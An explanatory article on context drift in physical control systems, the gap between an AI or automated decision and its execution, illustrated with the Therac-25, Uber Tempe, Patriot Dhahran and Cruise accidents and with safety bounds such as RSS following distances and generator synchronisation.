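# Context drift between an AI decision and its execution in physical control systems

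## What happens between a decision and its physical effect

In the control of machines, context drift is a change in a condition that a decision relied on, occurring after the decision but before its physical effect. An AI system chooses an action using information about the world at one moment, and a motor, valve or breaker carries it out later. If the condition changes in between, a correct decision becomes a wrong action, even if no component is faulty.

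*Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues, 2026) describes an assembly station that people share with a robot. The conveyor is stopped while the station waits, and a planner built on a language model decides to restart it and pick the next part. The model takes about a second to reach this decision, and a person may have to approve the restart before it goes ahead. Meanwhile, an operator pauses the line to clear a jam. The restart command that reaches the controller is well formed, and nothing in it shows an error. If the controller obeys, the restart may move a robot arm toward the operator.

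The planner chose to restart the line, which is acceptable only if two stated preconditions hold: the line is in RUN mode, and the gripper is open. A line in RUN mode can stand still while it waits, which is why a restart made sense. The pause takes the line out of RUN mode, so the first precondition no longer holds.

### The instants in order

Six instants matter between the sensors and the moving belt.

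1. Measurement: sensors record that the line is in RUN mode and the gripper is open.
2. Decision: the planner takes in that picture and goes for a restart. D'Agati and colleagues count inference, the model's computing time, among the delays that follow the decision, so the clock starts when the planner begins its work and not when its answer appears.
3. Validation: software between the planner and the machine compares the proposal with the latest state on record, and rejects it if the proposal is too old or a precondition fails.
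4. Last check: immediately before the command goes out, software compares it with the state of the plant one final time.
5. Release: the command enters the messaging layer that carries it to the controller. A revocation that arrives after the last check comes too late to hold it back.
6. Effect: the conveyor starts.

D'Agati and colleagues start at the decision and order the events as t_d < t_v ≤ t_ℓ < t_m ≤ t_a, which are the times of decision, validation, last check, release and effect. Validation can also be the last check, and the release can happen at the same time as the effect. In this arrangement, the last check must come before the release because the software has to read the state before acting on it. The time from the last check to the effect is the unprotected interval. If the operator presses pause during this interval, the conveyor starts anyway.

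The execution gap is the time from a decision to its physical effect. (D'Agati and colleagues use the phrase for the failure itself, but here it always means the time.) Data age is the time since the sensors took the measurements behind the decision, and it includes the execution gap. *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action* (Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat, 2026) divides the age of the evidence at the moment of action into the time from the evidence's last verification to the decision and the time from the decision to the action. Better sensors and faster updates shorten only the first part. *Beyond LLM Serving* (Jung, Moon and colleagues, 2026) calls data age in robotics "observation staleness" and defines it as the time from when a robot's camera captures an image to when the robot executes the action based on it.

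An example with invented figures shows the difference. Suppose the sensors report at 0 seconds, the planner takes in the report at 0.2, its answer is ready at 1.2, an operator confirms at 9.2, the last check runs at 9.25 and the belt moves at 9.3. The execution gap is 9.1 seconds, the data age is 9.3 seconds and the unprotected interval is 0.05 seconds. If a colleague pauses the line at 5 seconds, the context changes inside the gap, but the last check can still catch it. The check can't catch a pause at 9.27 seconds because it has already run.

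Whether the check catches the pause at 5 seconds depends on where it reads the line's mode. The cell's programmable logic controller (PLC), the industrial computer that runs the conveyor, holds the authoritative value, which makes it the state owner. The planner and the checking software usually read a replica, a copy in a shared database that the PLC updates after the mode changes. Because the replica lags, a check against it can pass a restart after the PLC has already registered the pause. In practice, the unprotected interval therefore starts at the last update that reached the replica. A single action may also depend on several state owners. In the conveyor example, the factory's scheduling system, known as a manufacturing execution system, might switch the station to another product variant, and the PLC would hold only a copy of that setting.

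The planner's own memory can cause a similar error. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (Grid Robotics, 2026), a review of robots directed by foundation models, emphasizes the difference between a past event ("the cup was grasped") and a current state ("the cup is still held"). A log entry about the gripper opening records a past event, but a restart requires the current state. Even a correct reading of the current mode can mislead, because an operator may have paused and resumed the line before the check. The mode is then the same as it was before the pause, so detecting the change requires a version counter.

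Programmers have long known this race as "time of check to time of use" (TOCTOU). A program checks a condition, such as who may write to a file, and acts on the result a moment later, when the condition may have changed. Bishop and Dilger analysed the race in file accesses in 1996, and since 2025 several groups have studied it in software agents built on language models.

### Where the time goes

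People tend to think first of the delay from inference, which alone ranges from under a tenth of a second to well over ten seconds. The learned policy in *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026), which turns camera images and an instruction directly into arm movements, needs 80 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card. Jung and colleagues measured 117 to 396 milliseconds for four such policies on the same model of card, and 304 to 2,603 milliseconds on the kind of low-power chip that fits inside a robot. Planners, which choose the task and leave the movements to other software, are often slower. A small vision-language model in *DynaHarness* (2026) took a median of 913 milliseconds per call. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* describes an architecture in which the planner runs only on demand or when an event triggers it, while the skills and the control of the body run at their own rates. A robot can therefore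 be executing an old decision even when its body control is fast.

Checking a decision before execution also takes time. In the assembly system of *Replanning Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks with Vision-Language Models via Semantic and Physical Dual-Correction* (2026), about 30 seconds pass between a person's instruction and the robot's movement. One model takes 17.7 seconds on average to select the action, and another takes roughly 13 to correct that selection. The correction makes a bad choice less likely, but the workbench can change while it runs. Faster models without a reasoning step would cut each round to a few seconds, but their answers would be less stable.

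Network delay is short inside a building and grows with distance. *Acting While Understanding* (2026) reports 10 to 15 milliseconds of communication delay between a robot and the server that computes its movements. D'Agati and colleagues measured the time to open a connection as 1.2 milliseconds over an emulated network inside one machine, 6.6 over local Wi-Fi and 62 over a wide-area link. The controller adds a small delay because a PLC reads its inputs and executes commands in a repeating cycle called the scan, which ran every 10 milliseconds in their experiments.

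Delays are longer for driverless vehicles that ask distant humans for advice. Seven companies answered questions from US Senator Edward J. Markey, and his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* reports that some of them disclosed average one-way delays of 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, with worst cases of 333 milliseconds for Zoox and 500 for May Mobility. Waymo's *Advice, Not Control* gives median delays of about 150 milliseconds to its centres in the United States and 250 to those abroad.

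Those figures cover the communication link but leave out the human response time. The senator had also asked how long it takes for a human to begin dealing with a vehicle's request, and how long the vehicle then takes to execute the human's instruction. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, gave no number, explaining that a truck whose request goes unanswered will carry out a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway. That is a reasonable answer about safety, but it leaves the human share of the delay unmeasured, and this share may well be the largest when a person has to interpret a scene and decide what to do. Human delays are also becoming more common by design. *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (2026), which brings a language-model agent to PLC programming, adopts the established pattern in which an agent waits for explicit human approval before a high-stakes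 call, because an uncontrolled command to hardware can cause damage and downtime. This protects against poor decisions but also delays the execution of good ones.

Queueing time is harder to quantify because it depends on the plant's schedule. D'Agati and colleagues asked instead how long a decision can wait before it is out of date. They took the event log of a job shop, a plant that routes varied orders through shared machines, and imagined decisions being made about idle machines. When they spread the decisions evenly over idle time, the machine had left its idle state within a minute in 0.13% of cases and within an hour in 5.4%. When they placed one decision at the moment each machine fell idle, the shares were 14% and 43%. The difference is probably so large because many idle periods are short, while evenly spread decisions fall mostly in the long ones, where the machine is less likely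 to change state soon. One log from one plant can't establish a general rate, as D'Agati and colleagues say, but it does show that the risk depends on how quickly the plant is changing when the decision is made, as well as on the length of the gap.

The time a machine takes to move adds to the gap between a decision and its full physical effect. A clear example is NASA's Perseverance rover, which made its first AI-planned drives in December 2025. Anthropic's model Claude plotted the waypoints from orbital images, and engineers tested the resulting commands on a virtual replica of the rover before sending them. The drive of December 10 covered 246 metres in two hours and 30 minutes, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). A signal takes about twenty minutes to reach Mars, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned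 Mars Rover Drive*, so the rover covered the last metres at least two hours and 50 minutes after transmission. D'Agati and colleagues count the start of the commanded action as its effect, which suits a conveyor. During a long movement, however, conditions can change after the start, so even a perfect check at that point can't confirm what they will be an hour later. The rover could tolerate a gap of hours because the rocks around it don't move and because it compared path options itself as it drove.

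At the fast end, adding 80 milliseconds of inference on one robot to 10 to 15 milliseconds of transport on another gives an execution gap of about a tenth of a second. At the slow end, a decision can be hours old when the machine acts on it. Merimi and colleagues tested delays of up to three days, but their tests used invented decisions by a software assistant, such as a choice of restaurant, and involved no machinery.

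### What context drift is not

A decision is wrong from the start if the action would have been wrong even had it taken effect instantly. If the planner misread the gripper as open, for example, acting faster would not have helped. The remedy is better perception or a better model. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026), a review by the founder of a company in this field, describes a warehouse robot that takes a shortcut because a pallet is hidden from its sensors or its map is out of date. Missing the hidden pallet is a decision error. So is relying on the old map, if the aisle had filled up before the robot chose its route. If the aisle filled up afterwards, the same collision would be context drift.

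Outcome figures rarely separate bad decisions from good ones that became outdated before they were carried out. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) reports that 88% of the process sequences that language-model agents generated for a modular production system ran and met their objectives, but that figure alone does not distinguish between these causes of failure. Individual incidents can be just as hard to classify. A Waymo vehicle passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote human assistant, and the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asks whether a slow connection had shown the assistant an outdated scene. If the assistant instead saw the sign and misjudged it, the error was an ordinary mistake. Telling the two apart requires knowing when the sign came out, when the image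 left the vehicle and when the advice went back.

Model drift is a mismatch between a model's training data and the present world. Language models do worse on text written after their training, and a factory may introduce a new part after engineers have trained its vision system. The mismatch grows over months, and retraining or a search tool helps. Neither would have helped the conveyor planner, whose information about the line was correct when it made the decision.

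People also use "context drift" to describe a language model losing track of a long conversation. In that case, the model fails to use information that is still in the text it receives. For example, a planner might order a production line to restart after overlooking an operator's instruction, fifty messages earlier, to keep it off until noon. Rechecking the line's mode would not catch this error, because nothing in the plant has changed since the decision.

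### Kinds of evidence

There are four kinds of evidence on context drift. An accident investigation can establish that a machine acted on an outdated state and what followed, but it covers only one event and doesn't count the times the same gap did no harm. Calculations and proofs show how far a process can move during a given delay, or what a check guarantees, as long as their assumptions match the plant. In a controlled experiment, researchers inject the change at a known moment, so they can identify which mechanism catches it. D'Agati and colleagues concede that such tests prove an effect is possible but don't show how common it is in working plants. Measuring frequency requires records from systems in service, but these are often too coarse (the job-shop log resolves nothing below a minute) or are a company's account of its own design. For example, Zoox's assurance that its vehicles would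 not act on stale guidance that conflicts with reality describes what the vehicles should do. Finding out whether they do it would require a record of rejected advice.

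## Accidents in which a machine acted on an outdated state

Few accident investigations record events in enough detail to distinguish context drift from a decision that was wrong from the start, but an investigation of a medical machine from the 1980s does.

### Therac-25: a correction within eight seconds

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built the Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with either electrons or X-rays. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed six accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which patients received massive overdoses. The two at the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler are cases of context drift.

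On March 21, 1986, the operator at Tyler typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed return until she reached the bottom of the screen, where the terminal displayed "verified" and "beam ready". Then she turned the beam on. The patient had been prescribed 180 rads, an older unit of radiation dose. Later simulations indicated that the patient could have received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second. The patient died of complications five months later. On April 11, the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who died within three weeks.

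The machine had begun to prepare for the treatment before she corrected the entry. Leveson and Turner explain the sequence in the software:

1. The keyboard routine stored the mode and energy in a shared variable of two bytes.
2. A second routine read one of the bytes, looked up the operating parameters for that mode and started to set the machine's bending magnets, which took about eight seconds.
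3. During those eight seconds, a timing routine ran several times. It looked for edits only while a certain flag was on, and it switched the flag off during its first run. Any later edit went unnoticed.
4. Meanwhile, another routine read the other byte and moved the turntable, which has a different position for each mode.

The turntable could therefore match the corrected prescription while the operating parameters still matched the old one. The software apparently did not check for this mismatch. The prescription held the authoritative value, and the parameters were a copy that had stopped updating.

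After the magnets were ready, the software did check whether data entry was complete, but it recorded only that the cursor had reached the bottom line at some point, not whether it was still there. At Tyler, the cursor had left that line and come back, so the change was undone before the check, like the pause and restart of the conveyor line. AECL later added a variable that showed when the cursor was away from the line, which would catch an edit in progress but not a finished one. To catch finished edits, AECL also kept the magnet flag on until all the magnets were ready, so that the timing routine looked for edits on every run. A version counter on the prescription, compared again just before the beam started, would probably have caught both kinds of edit.

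The older Therac-20 contained the same bug, but according to Leveson and Turner it had independent hardware circuits that monitored the scanning of the electron beam and kept the beam from turning on when the error occurred. Such a protection, called an interlock, refuses a command unless given conditions hold at that moment. At the University of Chicago, the bug was only a nuisance that blew fuses and tripped breakers when new students edited the settings in unusual ways. AECL relied more on software in the Therac-25 and left out some of these hardware protections. The Therac-25 could still cut the beam when it detected a fault, but this took about 0.3 seconds, by which time the patient had received the overdose. A radiation dose cannot be reversed, so a check that acts only after the dose begins is of little use.

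Ordinary testing missed the fault because the fault depended on timing. After the first accident at Tyler, AECL's engineers ran the machine for a day and could not reproduce the error message, and the clinic put the machine back into service on April 7. The hospital's physicist, working with the operator, discovered only after the second accident that the error depended on how fast the edits were typed. He had to practise before he could type fast enough to trigger it at will. An AECL engineer also failed to reproduce it until the physicist explained how quickly he had to type.

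In *The Therac-25*, a look back at the case thirty years later, Leveson notes that software often controls the hardware backups that machines still have. Such a backup protects against an outdated state only if it reads the machine directly. If it reads the same shared variable as the rest of the software, it can let the same error through.

### Tempe: a second spent on verification

The delay at Tyler came from hardware that needed time to set, but part of the delay in the crash at Tempe, Arizona, was deliberate. On March 18, 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its experimental driving software struck and killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. A human operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The table is based on data from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled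 by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's classification of the pedestrian | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle, outside the car's path | Radar detects her for the first time |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | 44.6 to 44.8 | Changes between unknown object, vehicle and bicycle, always outside the car's path | Software discards her earlier positions at each change |
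| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object, stationary, partly in the car's path | Software plans to steer around her to the right |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Steering plan is no longer possible; software begins to suppress braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Suppression ends; software sounds an alert and starts a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | No new classification | Operator takes the steering wheel |

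The steering plan lasted 0.3 seconds. It relied on free space to the right of the pedestrian and, according to the NTSB, was valid when the software made it. The pedestrian then kept walking into that space. In this narrow sense, the plan is an example of context drift. It also rested on the software's incorrect prediction that a walking person would stay where she was. The software had discarded the record of her movement and was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. A correct prediction would have ruled out the plan from the start.

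Uber's software withheld the brakes for one second in an emergency, which Uber defined as any case in which avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or changing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. The delay gave the software time to verify the hazard and calculate another path, or the operator time to take over, although the software did not alert the operator when the second began. Uber was concerned that false alarms could make the car brake violently and unnecessarily.

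The verification lengthened the execution gap, and at the recorded speeds the car travelled almost 19 metres during that second. A machine that keeps moving while it verifies a danger changes the remaining distance, which is one of the conditions it is verifying.

At the last check, 0.2 seconds before impact, the software correctly determined that the situation was still dangerous, but its fallback for when it couldn't carry out its plan was weak. The design allowed the software to brake as hard as its limits permitted only if this would prevent the collision. Otherwise, the car slowed gradually and alerted the operator. When the one-second suppression began, the software could already no longer have avoided the collision within those limits. However, the suppression and the weak fallback together removed the chance to make the impact less severe.

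The car's factory-fitted Volvo emergency braking could have acted in time, but it was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between their commands. When Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, its system started braking 1.4 seconds before impact, avoided the collision in 17 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Uber's software recognised the emergency only 0.2 seconds later than Volvo's system started braking, which suggests that much of the benefit came from braking at once. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real result might have been worse.

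Uber then removed the suppression and allowed emergency braking even when it could only make a collision less severe. It also changed the software to keep a person's earlier positions when their classification changed. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised software began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Better prediction probably accounts for most of this improvement, because the original software took 4.4 seconds from first detecting the pedestrian to recognising the danger, and the suppression added only one more second.

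### Dhahran: an error in the clock

Data can also be older than the machine calculates. The US Army's Patriot system, which shoots down aircraft and missiles, used a target's speed and the time of its last detection to predict where it would be when the radar next looked. The radar then processed only the part of the sky around the predicted position, an area called the range gate. If the object appeared there, the system confirmed it as a target.

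According to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an investigation by the US General Accounting Office, the computer lost a little precision when it converted its running time into the form that the calculation needed. The system's clock counted tenths of a second as a whole number, and the computer could hold only 24 bits. The error grew with the time since the last restart:

| Hours of continuous operation | Time error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
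|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The range gate shifts by roughly the time error multiplied by the target's speed, which is about 2,000 metres per second in these figures. An error of a third of a second, which would matter little for a conveyor, put the range gate nearly 700 metres away from the missile.

On February 25, 1991, the Patriot battery defending the air base at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, had been running for more than 100 hours. The range gate had moved so far that the system could not track an incoming Iraqi Scud missile, and the battery did not fire. The Scud hit an army barracks and killed 28 American soldiers.

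Unlike in the accident at Tyler, no condition changed unexpectedly after a decision, since the software was supposed to predict the missile's movement. The harm also came from the system's failure to act. Even so, the cause was an error in data age, because the software miscalculated how much time had passed since the last detection. The same kind of error can cause failures in a check that uses time stamps to reject old commands.

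The last check was to confirm the target in the range gate, but this check used the same faulty time as the prediction, so it could not reveal the error and filtered out the real target. Comparing the time with an independent clock might have revealed the error. Limiting how long the system ran between restarts would have been simpler, since a restart took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero.

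The Army had the figures to calculate how long a Patriot system could run before it would lose a Scud. On February 11, the Patriot Project Office, which maintained the software, received Israeli data that showed the range gate shifting by 20% after eight hours. Its officials said that the system would lose a Scud at a shift of 50%. Since the shift grows in proportion to time, it would reach 50% after 8 × 50/20 = 20 hours. GAO found that the officials did not use the data in this way. On February 21, they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. They had released corrected software on February 16, but it did not reach Dhahran until February 26, the day after the attack.

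### Cruise: wrong from the moment of contact

The collision of October 2, 2023, in San Francisco looks at first like another case in which a machine acted on an old picture of the world. A driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian, stopped and then drove on with her underneath. A human driver in the next lane had struck her first and thrown her into the car's path. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, put together a timeline from reports that Cruise had commissioned:

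- 0 seconds: the front bumper hits the pedestrian, and the software classifies the collision as a side impact.
- 0.23 seconds: the left front wheel runs over her.
- 1.78 seconds: the car stops.
- 1.83 seconds: the car starts moving again in order to pull over.
- 5.8 seconds: the spinning of a wheel puts the software into a restricted mode that brings the car to a gradual stop.
- 8.8 seconds: the car comes to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet.

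The classification was wrong when the software made it, since the car had hit her with its front. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the engineering firm Exponent found this error led the car to pull over. She had been under the car for more than a second and a half when it moved off, so pulling over would have been wrong even if it had happened instantly. The error was in the decision, and repeating the check against the same stored classification would have given the same result.

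New information could have corrected the error. A side camera showed the pedestrian's legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but neither classified nor tracked them. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds, but it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that the car should have needed at least their approval before moving again. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) also lists waiting for remote confirmation as a way to avoid the dragging.

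Waiting to verify made matters worse at Tempe, because the Uber vehicle was driving toward a pedestrian at more than 40 mph and its options shrank with every moment. Waiting would have helped in San Francisco, where the Cruise vehicle had already stopped and staying in place would have been much safer than moving. A delay for verification is therefore least harmful when the machine is already in a state that it can safely hold. Standing still isn't always safe, but for a car that has hit a person it is usually a better default than driving on.

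A Waymo vehicle struck a student in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, and stopped in its lane almost immediately. A remote assistant called 911 and later directed the vehicle to move to the kerb, according to a preliminary NTSB account.

### Austin: an answer before the manoeuvre

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident in Austin, Texas, on January 12, 2026. A Waymo vehicle with nobody inside stopped for an oncoming school bus that was picking up children. It sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly replied "No" while the vehicle was still stopped. The vehicle then drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still extended. No crash occurred.

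The order of events fits context drift, but the account does not establish it. The arms were "still extended", so they had probably been out when the assistant answered, which would make the answer a human error from the start. The senator's question about slow connections remains open because the account omits the times of the image the assistant saw, the answer and the vehicle's departure.

The account describes no check after the assistant's answer. Checking the bus again just before moving off might have caught the error in either case, but the vehicle had requested help because it needed someone to identify the signals. A more cautious rule would keep the vehicle waiting as long as its cameras showed anything that might be a stop arm. That rule would sometimes leave vehicles stopped behind harmless objects, a problem similar to the needless braking that Uber feared.

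In December 2025, a month before this incident, Waymo had told the US road safety regulator that it was recalling 3,067 vehicles for a software update. The NTSB has since added a March 25 incident to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months. The Austin incident is only a possible case of context drift until the NTSB publishes the missing times.

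### Limits of the case reports

After an accident, investigators know which signal mattered, so the right check looks more obvious than it was. Uber's one-second suppression is hard to defend after a death, but the false alarms it was meant to prevent are also dangerous. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the suppression. However, it was by then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, which is weak evidence about a car at 45 mph. The estimates of what other software would have done came from Volvo and Uber, which both had an interest in the result.

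Calling an accident a case of context drift also singles out one of several causes. The NTSB found that the probable cause of the Tempe crash was the operator's distraction by her phone, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. Leveson and Turner warn that attributing an accident to a single cause is usually a serious mistake. They had to infer much of AECL's software practice from letters and other documents, because detailed information was unavailable. The evidence on Cruise has different gaps, because the law firm Quinn Emanuel, whose report Cruise (2024) released, examined what the company had told regulators and left vehicle safety to others.

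The reports also don't include a base rate. The Tyler clinic had treated more than 500 patients with its Therac-25 before the first accident, but that number doesn't show how many treatments involved a quick correction. Uber's test vehicles had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, but a list of crashes omits the times when braking was suppressed without harm. The closest thing to a frequency comes from the Therac-20 in Chicago, where fuses blew and breakers tripped sometimes three times a week with new students and then not at all for months. This is only one machine with unusual users, but it suggests that near misses can be far more common than injuries.

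The two older systems ran fixed programs and did not use machine learning, which made their faults easier to trace. The physicist at Tyler could reproduce the overdose once he knew the keystrokes and the timing. A learned model may respond differently to small changes in its input, so investigators could find it harder to show what a decision relied on. The Therac-25's eight-second gap came from its magnets, and its software spent almost no time choosing what to do, whereas the language-model planner in the conveyor example needs about a second for that choice alone.

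## Calculations of how far a process moves during a delay

If designers know how fast the relevant condition can change, they can calculate in advance how much delay a machine tolerates, whereas an accident report describes a single delay after the fact.

### The simplest bound

Suppose an action is safe while some quantity stays below a limit, and the last measurement found it a distance m below that limit. This distance is the margin. If the quantity rises at a rate of at most v, it rises by at most v × A by the time the data are A seconds old. The action is therefore still safe when it takes effect if

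v × A ≤ m

For example, a planner decides to empty a batch into a tank that other pipes are also filling. The level rises by at most 2 centimetres per second, and the last reading was 10 centimetres below the highest level at which the batch still fits. The decision is therefore safe for at least 10/2 = 5 seconds after that reading. This period is its validity window, during which the controller may use it. The window starts at the reading because the level keeps rising while the planner computes. If the planner answers four seconds after the reading, one second remains to approve the decision, send it to the controller and move the valve.

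Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, state the same condition in control steps. If a value changes by at most b per step, an approval K steps old still holds as long as K × b ≤ m. They round the elapsed time up to whole steps, so with a controller that runs every 0.25 seconds, a delay of 2 seconds counts as eight steps and 2.1 seconds as nine. The bound is only as reliable as the value of b. Their method estimates b by averaging recent changes because the true maximum is unknown, and they note that an abrupt change can exceed this estimate.

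A moving machine travels some distance during the delay and then more while braking. In an example from Or, a warehouse robot drives at 1.2 metres per second, with 0.25 seconds between perception and control. It covers 0.3 metres before it starts to brake and 0.45 metres while braking at 1.6 metres per second squared. With a safety margin of 0.2 metres, it needs 0.95 metres of clear floor. If something blocks its view so that it can rely on only 0.8 metres, it should not go ahead. With a delay of one second, the same robot would need 1.85 metres and would cover nearly two thirds of that before it started to brake.

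Or also gives a general form of the rule, in which a guard permits an action only if the action is safe in every state the plant could be in. As the data age, the set of possible states grows, so the guard permits fewer actions.

### Following distance

The robot's calculation assumes that its speed stays constant during the delay. A stricter calculation comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed at the technology company Mobileye. For two cars in one lane, the safe distance is

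d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car may accelerate at a rate of up to a during the response time and then brakes at a rate of at least b. The front car brakes at a rate of at most B. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

The table applies the formula to a car approaching a stationary obstacle at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a = 2 and b = 4 metres per second squared.

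| Response time (seconds) | Distance before braking (metres) | Braking distance (metres) | Total (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 51 | 53 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 55 | 65 |
| 1 | 21 | 61 | 82 |
| 2 | 44 | 72 | 116 |

A two-second delay adds 66 metres. The simple bound, speed times delay, accounts for 40 of them. The other 26 come from assuming that the car accelerates towards the obstacle until it responds. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the rules, explains that the car could do anything during the response time, so the worst case is full acceleration. The car could still be carrying out a decision to speed up that it made when the road was clear.

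The proof has two steps. First, the gap between the cars is smallest either at the start or when both have stopped, so it is enough to compare their stopping distances. Second, whenever the gap becomes unsafe, the rear car must start braking within ρ seconds, and if it stops, it must stay stopped until the gap is safe. Each dangerous episode therefore ends without the rear car hitting the front one, and the same argument applies to the next episode.

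The proof still holds if the delay varies, as long as it never exceeds ρ. A car that keeps the distance required for a half-second delay but takes two seconds to respond is about 51 metres short. The proof also fails if the front car brakes harder than B or reverses. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the rear car can't know the true value of B. A higher value covers more cars but requires longer gaps, and an infinite one means treating every car ahead as if it stood still, which would make normal traffic impossible. The researchers want regulators to set the parameters.

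When two cars drive towards each other, the safe distance depends on the response times of both. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a formal verification of the RSS rules, also covers this case. If both cars travel at 20 metres per second with the parameters from the table, the safe distance doubles to 131 metres for a response time of half a second and 232 metres for two seconds.

### Closing a generator breaker

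A generator produces an alternating voltage. Before a breaker connects it to the grid, the generator's voltage must match the grid's in size, frequency and phase, which is the position within the cycle. Any difference in frequency, known as slip, makes the two voltages drift apart:

phase error in degrees = 360 × slip in hertz × delay in seconds

At a slip of 0.1 Hz, a phase error of 3.6 degrees builds up in 0.1 seconds and one of 72 degrees in 2 seconds. Industry standards require generators to withstand an error of up to 10 degrees and a slip of up to 0.067 Hz, according to IEEE PSRC's *Practices for Generator Synchronizing Systems* (2024), a report by a committee of power engineers. At that maximum slip, two voltages that start aligned are 10 degrees apart after 0.41 seconds. A planner that needs a second to answer can therefore decide to connect a generator, but a faster device has to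 time the closing of the breaker.

If the breaker closes at the wrong moment, the grid abruptly forces the generator into phase. In IEEE PSRC's worked example, closing at 180 degrees sends six times the rated current through the windings. Manufacturers brace the windings for a short circuit at the generator's terminals, which causes five times the rated current. The twisting force on the shaft peaks at around 120 degrees. In one turbine model, an error of 60 degrees was as violent as a short circuit, and in another system the dangerous range began at 70 degrees, so the 72-degree error from a two-second delay would be dangerous in both. Some of the damage is metal fatigue, which can accumulate unnoticed over several bad closings. In December 2020, a bad closing damaged the rotor of a large steam turbine generator, which was out of service for 98 days at a total cost of about $16 million.

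A synchronism-check relay guards against this. It measures the voltages on both sides of the open breaker and lets a closing signal through only while the phase error is within a set window around zero. The relay is an interlock in the breaker's own circuit, so it applies whether a human operator or an automatic system sent the signal, and however old the decision is.

The relay's own checking can take time, though. Older models can't measure slip directly, so they infer it from how long the phase error stays inside the window. Because the voltages keep drifting while the relay waits, engineers had to widen the window. Newer relays measure slip directly, so the window can be narrower.

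The breaker also takes time to close, so an automatic synchroniser sends the signal early. If the breaker takes 0.1 seconds and the slip is 0.1 Hz, the signal should be sent 3.6 degrees before the voltages align. This works only if the breaker closes on time. *Avoid Generator and System Damage Due to a Slow Synchronizing Breaker* (Gross, Anderson and Young, 1997) describes what happened at the Pleasant Prairie plant in Wisconsin on July 14, 1992, when a breaker took about three seconds to close. By then the generator was more than 90 degrees ahead of the grid. Vibration shut down its turbine within two seconds, and the power swings also shut down the plant's other turbine. Checking the phase before sending the signal did not prevent this, because synchronisers and synchronism-check relays give no protection once the breaker has received the signal. The plant's owner found at least 15 other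 cases of delayed closing in a sample of trouble reports from the previous ten years.

Wrong measurements can make the relay allow an out-of-phase closing even without a delay. *A Tale of Two Out-of-Phase Synchronizing Events at BC Hydro* (Nagpal, Gu and colleagues, 2022) traces a closing at 180 degrees to a wiring error that inverted the reference voltage. The synchroniser, the operators' phase display and the synchronism-check relay all received this voltage, so none of them could reveal the error, just as the Patriot's check shared the clock fault of the decision it was checking.

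### The point of no return

An action becomes irreversible when no available action can restore an acceptable state. The point of no return is the last moment when an abort can still do so. It comes before the harm because an abort takes time to work. The Therac-25 could not shut off its beam before the overdose was complete, so its point of no return had passed before the beam came on.

The point of no return depends on the means of aborting as well as on the action. Once the coil of a typical breaker has received the signal to close, the breaker must close fully before it can open again, and forcing it back could destroy it. For the breaker alone, the signal is therefore the point of no return. Gross and colleagues describe a scheme that moves this point later. The scheme keeps measuring the phase error after the signal and opens the neighbouring breakers if the first breaker is too slow.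 The slow breaker then connects the generator to a dead section of the switchyard, which does no harm. As an illustration, if the slip is 0.1 Hz and the neighbouring breakers take 0.1 seconds to open, the error grows by 3.6 degrees while they open. If damage begins at 60 degrees, the scheme must act before the error reaches 56.4 degrees.

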